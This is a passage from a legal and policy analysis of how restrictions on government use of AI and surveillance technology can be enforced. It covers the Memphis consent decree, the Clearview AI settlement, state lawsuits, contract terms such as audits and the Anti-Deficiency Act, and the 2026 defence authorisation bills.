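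Secrecy can stop such a suit before a court reaches that question. The two groups say that in civil cases about secret surveillance, the government always contests the plaintiffs' standing, then invokes the state secrets privilege if the plaintiffs have enough public evidence to continue. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency in 2015. An appeals court let its claim proceed in 2017, but the privilege ended the case in 2021.

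People suing a city face less secrecy but can still lose on the law. The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, sued Norfolk, Virginia, over cameras that read licence plates, and the court ruled for the city in 2026, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*.

### The Memphis decree

A government can settle a lawsuit by agreeing to limits stricter than the law. If a judge adopts the settlement as a consent decree, breaching it is contempt of court. The police surveillance that McQueen discusses violated a consent decree made 40 years earlier.

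Memphis police set up a Domestic Intelligence Unit in 1965. Its informers infiltrated student and political groups and reported on the 1968 sanitation workers' strike, according to the ACLU. The ACLU's Tennessee organisation and others sued in 1976. McQueen recounts that the city destroyed ten filing cabinets of records before it received an order to preserve them. In the 1978 decree that settled the case, the city promised not to engage in "political intelligence", which the decree defined as gathering information or otherwise investigating anyone's beliefs, opinions, associations or other exercise of First Amendment rights.

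The decree resembles a use restriction because it forbids some lawful conduct. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Opinion and Order* (2018), Judge Jon McCalla noted that the city had accepted duties "above and beyond those required by the Bill of Rights". The police could therefore break the decree without violating anyone's constitutional rights.

#### Who could enforce it

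In 2017 Memphis responded to a records request by releasing a list of people who needed a police escort to visit City Hall. Four activists on the list sued to enforce the decree. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Blanchard v. City of Memphis*, McCalla dismissed their claims that June because the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, does not let third-party beneficiaries enforce a consent decree. The activists' later appeal failed in 2022 because they missed the filing deadline.

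The ACLU of Tennessee joined the suit eight days after it began, and McCalla let it continue as a party to the decree. But the decree named the "American Civil Liberties Union in West Tennessee, Inc.", and the state had never registered a corporation with that name. The city argued that the named group was a separate organisation, and it took a trial to establish that it was a regional chapter of the ACLU of Tennessee. A group that settles with an agency over AI should therefore make sure the order names the group correctly and covers any successor.

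#### What the police did and what the judge ordered

Officers had searched social media for "Black Lives Matter", photographed protesters to keep a record of them, and used the "Bob Smith" account to enter a private Facebook group. The city argued that their purpose was public safety. McCalla accepted that this was the department's overall aim, but held that the decree banned political intelligence even when it served a legitimate goal.

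His reasoning could help a vendor whose restriction covers only "intentional" surveillance, because he judged purpose from the officers' actions, emails and testimony rather than the city's label. He also distinguished deliberate from accidental collection. An officer who searches for "kill police" and happens to find a lawful rally called "Do Not Kill Police" has not broken the decree. An officer who searches for "Black Lives Matter" has broken it, because the subject of the search is political belief. A contract could use the same distinction to define incidental surveillance of Americans.

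McCalla ordered the city to rewrite its regulation on political intelligence, train officers, and create a process for approving investigations that might touch on protected speech. He also appointed an independent monitor and required the city to give the court a list of its social media search terms every three months. In August 2020 he found that the police had left out searches made from officers' personal Facebook accounts. Requiring agencies to report how they query a model would similarly provide some of the information that Anthropic lacked about Claude Gov. However, the public cannot read Memphis's lists because the city files them under seal.

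The suit took 20 months to produce these orders, and the monitor's work was due to continue until July 2025. The ACLU of Tennessee won its legal fees, but the activists won nothing, because the judge aimed to secure compliance and compensate the party that had enforced the decree.

The decree does not bind federal agencies. When President Trump announced a deployment of federal agents and National Guard troops to Memphis in September 2025, the ACLU of Tennessee sent the city a letter, *Critical Compliance Requirements Under the Modified Kendrick Consent Decree* (2025). The letter warned that city police could not help those forces monitor lawful protests to keep records on people, even if the forces could lawfully do so alone.

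Advocacy groups could seek a decree like the one in Memphis against a federal agency that uses AI, but they would first need a lawsuit strong enough to make the government want to settle. The Memphis plaintiffs had evidence that a police unit had spied on political groups for years.

### The Clearview settlement

A group may find it easier to sue the vendor. Clearview AI sells access to a very large face recognition database. In May 2020 the ACLU and five other groups sued the company in an Illinois court, alleging that it had collected people's facial geometry without the consent that the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires. The parties settled two years later.

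The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also bars Clearview from giving access to Illinois state and local agencies, including police, for five years from 11 May 2022. Federal agencies can still use the database, even in Illinois.

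The groups could not have got this result by suing Illinois, because the biometric law exempts state and local government. Don Zoufal, a legal adviser to the state's police chiefs, made this point in ASIS International's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business*. By suing the vendor, the groups kept the product from agencies that could lawfully have used it.

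The settlement also avoided the dispute over standing that complicated the Memphis case. In the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview gave up any argument that the six groups or their successors lacked standing to enforce it. But the agreement bars third parties from enforcing it, so an Illinois resident who learned that the police still had access would have to persuade one of the groups to act. In return, the groups promised not to sue over the same business practices as long as Clearview complied. The ban on Illinois agencies ends in May 2027.

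A settlement like this could make a use restriction more durable. If the developer in the invented example had agreed in a court order not to supply its model for bulk monitoring, it could not drop the ban just because the agency offered more money. The agency could still buy another company's model. The federal government might also argue that a state court cannot restrict federal purchases. The Clearview settlement avoided that argument by exempting federal agencies.

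### Suits over a vendor's safety claims

Consumer protection laws forbid companies from deceiving the public, and a vendor's statements about its safeguards can be deceptive even if its government customer has done nothing illegal. State attorneys general can usually sue under these laws, but private plaintiffs often have to show that they lost money or property.

The government's use of a vendor's product has already led to disputes over such statements. Flock Safety sells licence plate cameras to local police. The ACLU of Maine's *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as It Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* reports that the company told a Colorado police chief that federal agencies no longer had access to his town's data, and that its chief executive told the press it had no federal contracts. Flock later admitted that it did. Exposure of the false statement led Flock to pause its cooperation with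 federal law enforcement in August 2025, before any court had ruled on the statement. A lawyer quoted in the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) doubted that the pause would achieve much. Courthouse News reports that California drivers have since sued Flock, and that they say four local governments have shut off its cameras or ended their contracts.

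States have also begun to sue AI developers over safety claims. Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and wants a court to make the company comply with its deceptive practices law, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, also alleging deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

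Suppose the developer in the example advertises that no government can use its model to read residents' messages in bulk, but the agency's contract doesn't include that ban. A state could ask a court to make the developer withdraw the claim, correct it and pay a penalty. That might push the developer to negotiate a binding ban, but the developer could also comply by deleting the advertisement. The agency would not be a party to the case and could continue the monitoring. Secrecy would make the claim hard to disprove, because the state would need the contract or evidence of how the agency used the model.

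Some consumer laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, cover unlawful business practices as well as deception. Four nonprofits used the California law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) to ask a judge to stop five AI companies from developing their most advanced models. A group could try the same law against a vendor that helps an agency break a privacy statute, but it would have more trouble if the agency's use was lawful.

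### State laws and local surveillance ordinances

A state can make a limit on government use law and enforce it against its own cities. California forbids public agencies to share licence plate data with federal or out-of-state police. In October 2025 its attorney general sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, for sharing data with police in at least 26 other states, according to Bloomberg Law's *License Plate Data Sharing Prompts California to Sue City* (2025). The attorney general could sue without being a party to the city's contract with Flock.

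Some local ordinances let residents sue as well. San Francisco and Oakland require city departments to get elected officials' approval for a written policy before they use surveillance technology. If a department breaks the policy, residents can ask a state court to order it to comply. In San Francisco, the city must first get notice and a chance to correct the violation, so a minor breach may never reach a judge.

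This kind of ordinance could solve much of Maria's problem if her city, not a federal agency, were monitoring her messages. The city could copy the developer's ban into the policy. Maria could then enforce the ban as local law without proving that anyone meant the contract to benefit her, and the vendor could not waive it. The policy would be public, but she would still need evidence of what the police did with the model. The city could amend the policy later, though residents would have a chance to object. A city cannot impose such a policy on a federal agency.

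### Oversight without a lawsuit

For federal agencies, officials and employees inside the system may be the only people who can see a breach.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can produce | How long it takes | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The inspector general, often after a complaint | A report with recommendations | Often months or years | Investigators can see classified records, but the public may not see the report |
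| Congress | Any member can ask questions; committees can issue subpoenas | Hearings, limits on funding or a new law | No fixed deadline | Some members can see classified material but generally cannot publish it |
| Records request | Anyone | Documents, by court order if necessary | 20 working days in principle, often much longer | Agencies can withhold classified and confidential business information |
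| Employee disclosure | An employee of the agency or a contractor | An investigation and protection from reprisals | About three weeks for an urgent intelligence matter to reach Congress, otherwise often months | Classified information must go through approved channels |

An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can examine whether the agency complies with its contracts even if the disputed use is lawful, which is an advantage over a constitutional suit. But the agency can reject an inspector general's recommendations, the Secretary of Defense can block some investigations on national security grounds, and the President can remove the inspector general. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

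Members of Congress can sometimes get an agency to reveal how it interprets the law. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology cite a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden as the source for the Pentagon's position that *Carpenter* does not require a court order to buy commercially available data. A vendor negotiating an any-lawful-use term could use such a letter to learn what the Pentagon considers lawful. Answers to Senator Warren's July 2026 questions about the Pentagon's AI agreements could serve the same purpose, but a senator acting alone cannot compel them.

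Records requests can expose a practice that nobody outside the government knew about, as the Memphis list shows. They work less well for classified AI. For example, the oversight section in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is redacted.

An employee who sees the misuse may know far more than any of these outsiders. Federal law protects defence contractors' employees who tell an inspector general or Congress about gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a violation of law related to a contract. A use that is lawful but breaches the contract does not fit these categories well, so an OpenAI engineer with a security clearance who saw the Pentagon break a contractual limit on surveillance might have to argue that the breach was an abuse of authority. The engineer could take classified evidence to an inspector general cleared to receive it, but could be prosecuted for giving it to a journalist.

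## Choosing between contract terms, technical controls and statute

A vendor has the most influence over a use restriction before it signs the contract. Afterwards, its main remedy is to bring slow claims for small sums. The vendor can ask for stronger contract terms or rely on technical controls that it runs itself. Congress can also limit the use by statute, which would bind the agency whichever vendor it chose.

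### Drafting a stronger restriction

Each of these terms would give someone more power than a ban alone would. A vendor has the best chance of getting them in an other transaction agreement or a contract negotiated under FAR Part 15. In a commercial purchase or schedule order, it can put them in its standard licence, but federal rules may override them.

| Term | Who gains power | Purchasing routes | What may defeat it |
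|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition instead of a promise | The developer, which may be able to sue for copyright infringement | Any route, if the government's contract includes the licence | A higher-ranking clause that permits the use, or a model on the developer's cloud, where the agency copies nothing |
| Use logs open to an outside auditor | The auditor, and the vendor that receives its findings | Easiest in a Part 15 contract or other transaction agreement | Classification, or rules limiting access to government data |
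| Right to suspend one use | Whoever runs the model | Any route, if the government's own contract grants the right | GSA's continued-performance term, if only the licence grants the right |
| Fixed sum for breach | The company that holds the government contract | Easiest in a Part 15 contract or other transaction agreement | The Anti-Deficiency Act, or the rule against penalties |
| Agreed arbitration | The vendor, which may get a faster decision | Any route in principle, where agency guidance allows it | Missing guidance, or no stated maximum award |
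| Named beneficiary with a right to sue | The people the restriction protects | Easiest in a Part 15 contract or other transaction agreement | The Anti-Deficiency Act, or a ruling that agencies cannot authorise such suits |

#### The Anti-Deficiency Act

The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit more money than Congress has made available, or to commit money before Congress provides it, unless another law allows it. Officials who break the Act face discipline, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime. A contracting officer therefore has a personal reason to refuse any term with an open-ended cost.

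Suppose the developer in the invented example wants the agency to pay $100 for each resident whose messages it monitors. The officer would probably have to refuse, because nobody can know the total at signing. A payment of $500,000 per month of monitoring, capped at $2 million, would be much safer if the agency had $2 million available to commit.

The Act doesn't prevent a court from awarding ordinary damages for breach, which the government usually pays from a permanent fund for court judgments. It becomes a problem when the contract itself promises money the agency may not have.

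Courts also refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is really a penalty, so the amount must be a reasonable estimate of the loss. The developer could defend $500,000 a month if it sold a licence that permits monitoring for $6 million a year more than the agency pays. Without such a price, it would have less to base the figure on, but courts are more willing to accept an estimate when the actual loss would be hard to prove.

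#### Audits, arbitration and suspension

An audit right may be the most valuable of the six terms, because the others do little if nobody discovers a breach. GSA's March draft clause would have made audits difficult. In its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected that the draft seemed to give the government ownership of logs and metadata as well as the model's outputs. The draft also limited human access to government data to what was "strictly necessary". The Coalition was mainly worried about technical support and quality checks, but a vendor that cannot look at the data for those purposes also cannot check it for misuse.

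An outside auditor with security clearances could partly solve this problem. The auditor would read the logs and tell both sides only whether the agency had broken the restriction, so the vendor would never see residents' messages. The agency would still have to agree to the audit. If the restriction covered only intentional surveillance, the auditor would also need some evidence of the agency's purpose.

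Arbitration could produce an answer sooner than a board or court. Before an agency uses binding arbitration, its head must issue guidance in consultation with the Attorney General, and each arbitration agreement must state a maximum award. An arbitrator could decide whether "bulk monitoring" includes incidental messages, but probably could not order the agency to stop if no statute allows it.

Of these terms, only a right to suspend a single use could stop the monitoring at once. It is also the term an agency is most likely to resist. After the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, an agency could cite a vendor's power to block a task as a reason to exclude the vendor, even if the contract grants that power.

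### How the three instruments compare

Even the best contract term has weaknesses that technical controls or a statute might not share.

| Test | Contract term | Vendor's technical control | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | Rarely, because most remedies come afterwards | Often, if the software can recognise the use | Sometimes, if officials obey it or a court intervenes in time |
| Independent of the vendor's commercial interest | No, because the vendor can waive it | No, because the vendor can loosen it | Yes |
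| Visible to the public | Only what the parties or a records request reveal | Very little | The text is public, but the use may be secret |
| Lasts when officials change | Until the contract ends or the parties amend it | Until the next update | Until Congress changes it, though officials may reinterpret it |
| Democratic authority | Limited to the consent of the officials who sign | Little, unless the contract authorises it | Strongest |

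Technical controls do best on prevention and worst on most of the other tests. OpenAI's classifiers could block a forbidden request immediately, but OpenAI could relax them to keep a customer, and the public might never find out. Statutes are nearly the reverse, weak on prevention and strong on most of the other tests. Agency regulations fall between contracts and statutes, since they apply to many vendors but senior officials can often waive or rewrite them.

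The instruments also work together. If Congress banned a use, an any-lawful-use term would no longer permit it. A vendor could then refuse the use without claiming any power over lawful operations, and might have a contract claim if the agency went ahead.

### Tillipman's case for public law

Tillipman argues that procurement cannot replace public law. She calls the present system "regulation by contract" and objects that agreements between an agency and one vendor lack the public deliberation and durability of a statute. They also bind only the parties that sign them. An agency with ten AI suppliers could therefore have ten different surveillance limits, and an official could choose the supplier with the weakest limit.

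Tillipman's main example is OpenAI's amendment of 2 March. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott had helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Altman then used social media to announce new terms on surveillance. Tillipman notes that public backlash, not a formal legal or governance review, produced the change. The public had no right to these stricter terms, and OpenAI and the Pentagon could loosen them later without telling anyone.

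She also connects the problem to the FAR rewrite. As the government removes standard rules, more depends on what each vendor negotiates, often under time pressure. The Pentagon and OpenAI negotiated their February agreement in a few days.

Her argument is strongest on independence, visibility and durability. It is less convincing as a reason for vendors to leave restrictions out of their contracts, and she doesn't claim that it is one. A company can refuse a term immediately, while Congress may take years to act. A contract can also forbid a use that Congress has never considered.

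Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, reaches a similar conclusion from a libertarian position. She thinks Congress, not officials or judges, should decide these questions, and proposes closing the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' data in bulk from brokers. She also wants limits on how agencies reuse data, changes to foreign intelligence surveillance law, and warrants or similar approval for some uses of technology. These rules would apply whether an agency analysed the data with Claude, another model or human staff.

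### Whether private firms should limit lawful uses

Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems and then keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks people accountable to the public, not profit-seeking companies, should set the terms of war.

The usual reply is that buyers routinely accept licence limits. The Navy, for example, could install Bitmanagement's program across its network only if it tracked the copies, and that condition did not put the company in charge of naval policy. A use restriction binds the government only if an authorised official agrees to it, and the government can refuse and buy something else, so on this view the restriction is part of what the government chose to buy.

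The comparison is only partly persuasive. A tracking condition protects the vendor's revenue, and a customer can usually get wider rights by paying more. A ban on surveillance or autonomous weapons concerns public policy, and the vendor may refuse to sell an exception at any price. The reply is strongest when a senior official knowingly accepts the ban and has other suppliers. It is weak when the agency receives the ban through an integrator's paperwork, or when only one model can do the job.

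In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) give three reasons for companies to set limits on government use of their products, though they accept that it sounds reasonable for governments to decide how products serve the public interest. National law may fall short of international human rights standards, a government may signal that it won't obey its own law, and a company that accepts any lawful use in the United States will find it harder to refuse the same demand from a more repressive state.

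The last reason is hard for an international company to dismiss. Under an any-lawful-use term, an authoritarian government could permit almost any use by changing its own law. The Pentagon could answer that American courts and legislatures can correct American law, and that a vendor can treat democracies differently. But the vendor would then be making a political decision about which governments to trust.

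#### What "lawful" leaves open

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) gives examples of uses that it treats as lawful but that AI companies' policies restrict. An agency might profile disability benefit applicants to find those most likely to give up an appeal. It might combine public posts and communications metadata into maps of people's behaviour, or continuously check its employees' social media for disloyalty.

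The advocacy group is probably wrong that nothing in current law prohibits the scheme in its benefits example. Applicants could challenge it under disability discrimination law or the constitutional right to due process, but they would have to discover it first, and a lawsuit could take years.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that what counts as lawful depends on the administration in power. It points to the Obama administration's surveillance and targeted killing programmes, which ran for years before meaningful court review. Human bureaucracies used to need months to carry out a questionable policy, which gave judges and Congress time to respond. An agency using AI might do the same in hours or days.

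This is a good argument for controls that work before harm occurs, but not necessarily for leaving vendors in charge of them. Congress could, for example, require an agency to get a judge's approval before a model searches Americans' data. That would restore some of the delay and put it under public authority.

### If a rival sells without the limit

One vendor's restriction doesn't stop an agency from buying a competitor's model. Suppose the agency in the invented example moves its $12 million contract to a rival that permits bulk monitoring. If the move takes four months, the restriction spares the residents monitoring for only those four months, and the developer loses a customer.

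A delay can still matter if a court or Congress acts in the meantime. An agency may also give up a minor forbidden use to avoid the cost of switching, particularly if the restricted model is much better than the alternatives. But it has less reason to do so as rival models catch up. The Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI on the day it excluded Anthropic, and by September it had moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

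A company's refusal can also influence a rival's contract terms. Anthropic did not preserve its own contract by refusing the Pentagon's clause. However, OpenAI later strengthened its surveillance ban after a public backlash that probably would not have happened if Anthropic had quietly accepted the clause.

Vendors could protect a limit from competition by all refusing to sell without it. An agreement to refuse, however, might violate antitrust law and would make the democratic objection much stronger. Each vendor can lawfully refuse on its own, but any of them can then win business by selling without the limit, as Altman expected at least one competitor to do.

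Banning vendors' limits can reduce competition too. The Coalition for Government Procurement warned that GSA's draft ban on refusals based on "discretionary policies" might stop agencies from buying current commercial products, because all modern foundation models contain safeguards. The Coalition's members had an interest in looser purchasing rules, but the concern was plausible because the draft did not define "discretionary policies."

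### Bills and defence authorisation provisions of 2026

A statute that limited the agency itself would prevent it from avoiding restrictions by switching to a less scrupulous vendor. By early December 2026, Congress had several proposals for such limits on the military, but the main ones were not yet law. Most depended on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy.

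#### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the AI provisions largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted them into the base text. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat quoted in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, took this as a sign that such limits were not controversial.

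The draft would write into law the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which now appears in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It would also make that requirement more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon could no longer remove these requirements by rewriting its directive.

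But the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons rather than banning them, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. Its only categorical ban is on AI decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Huddleston notes that the 2025 NDAA already had language to preserve "meaningful human control" over nuclear launches. The Arms Control Association considers the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

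The department would do most of the enforcement. Its operational testing office would check that systems work reliably, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A new repository would record failures and near misses, which could help Congress and inspectors general find problems. A vendor could argue that a weapon that violated the new requirements fell outside the contract's any-lawful-use term. The public would have more difficulty enforcing the requirements, because a statute that gives officials a duty does not automatically give anyone else a right to sue.

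#### The House bill

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, at least in a subcommittee draft from May. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a section that would direct the department to update Directive 3000.09 with rules on approval, testing, human involvement and auditability, but would let the department decide how strict those rules were. Other sections would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly.

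In June Representative Valerie Foushee filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would bar the department from funding AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a law enforcement officer conducted it. It would also bar AI surveillance that violated the Privacy Act or the department's privacy directive "as in effect on the date of the enactment". That wording would fix the directive's standards as of that date. OpenAI says its contract also fixes those standards at a particular time, but its published terms only partly show this.

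A funding ban has an additional means of enforcement, because officials who spent money on a forbidden system might violate the Anti-Deficiency Act. The warrant test might not cover data bought from brokers, since the government maintains that it can buy such data without a warrant. Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it or make it part of the bill.

#### The stand-alone bills

The *AI Guardrails Act* (Senator Slotkin's office, 2026), which Slotkin introduced in March, would prohibit three military uses of AI: nuclear launch, domestic mass surveillance, and the use of autonomous weapons to kill "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft). The last prohibition repeats the vague standard in the Pentagon's directive, so the bill's effect on weapons would depend on who interpreted "appropriate".

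Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act on 2 June. According to NOTUS, it would bar most fully autonomous weapons. It would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, which the Senate committee's draft would not do. The bill had no other sponsors at its launch, and Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate proposal, and Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam introduced another. The Senate committee used substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill.

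These bills would restrict the military directly. Representative Sam Liccardo instead tried to protect vendors. His amendment to the Defense Production Act would have prohibited agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology, but it failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. A company in Anthropic's position might have used the amendment to challenge an exclusion, but it would not have made an agency obey a restriction the agency had already accepted.

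The pressure to forbid vendors from limiting how the government uses their AI has come mainly from the executive branch, through Hegseth's any-lawful-use order and GSA's March draft. A later administration could withdraw such policies without Congress, just as this one adopted them.

#### Status in December 2026

Disputes unrelated to AI have held up the NDAA. On 14 July, a Senate vote to begin considering its bill, S. 4784, went 50–46, short of the 60 votes required (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats blocked it because of the Iran war. The House passed H.R. 8800 by 216 to 212 on 22 July and planned to attach a contentious voting bill before sending it to the Senate (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

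On 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune began moving an empty "shell" bill that could carry both the NDAA and temporary government funding. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Thune thought the NDAA could now pass, although the two parties had not settled the funding deal. Government funding was due to expire on 11 December. The final NDAA could keep the Senate's rules on human judgment, leave more to the Pentagon as the House draft did, or drop both. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with a Democratic House.

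Section 6602 of the 2026 NDAA already requires intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the AI they buy or build, including its "lawfulness" and "trustworthiness", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The article calls the framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance. Congress can ask for the results, but a duty to evaluate a model does not forbid any particular use of it.
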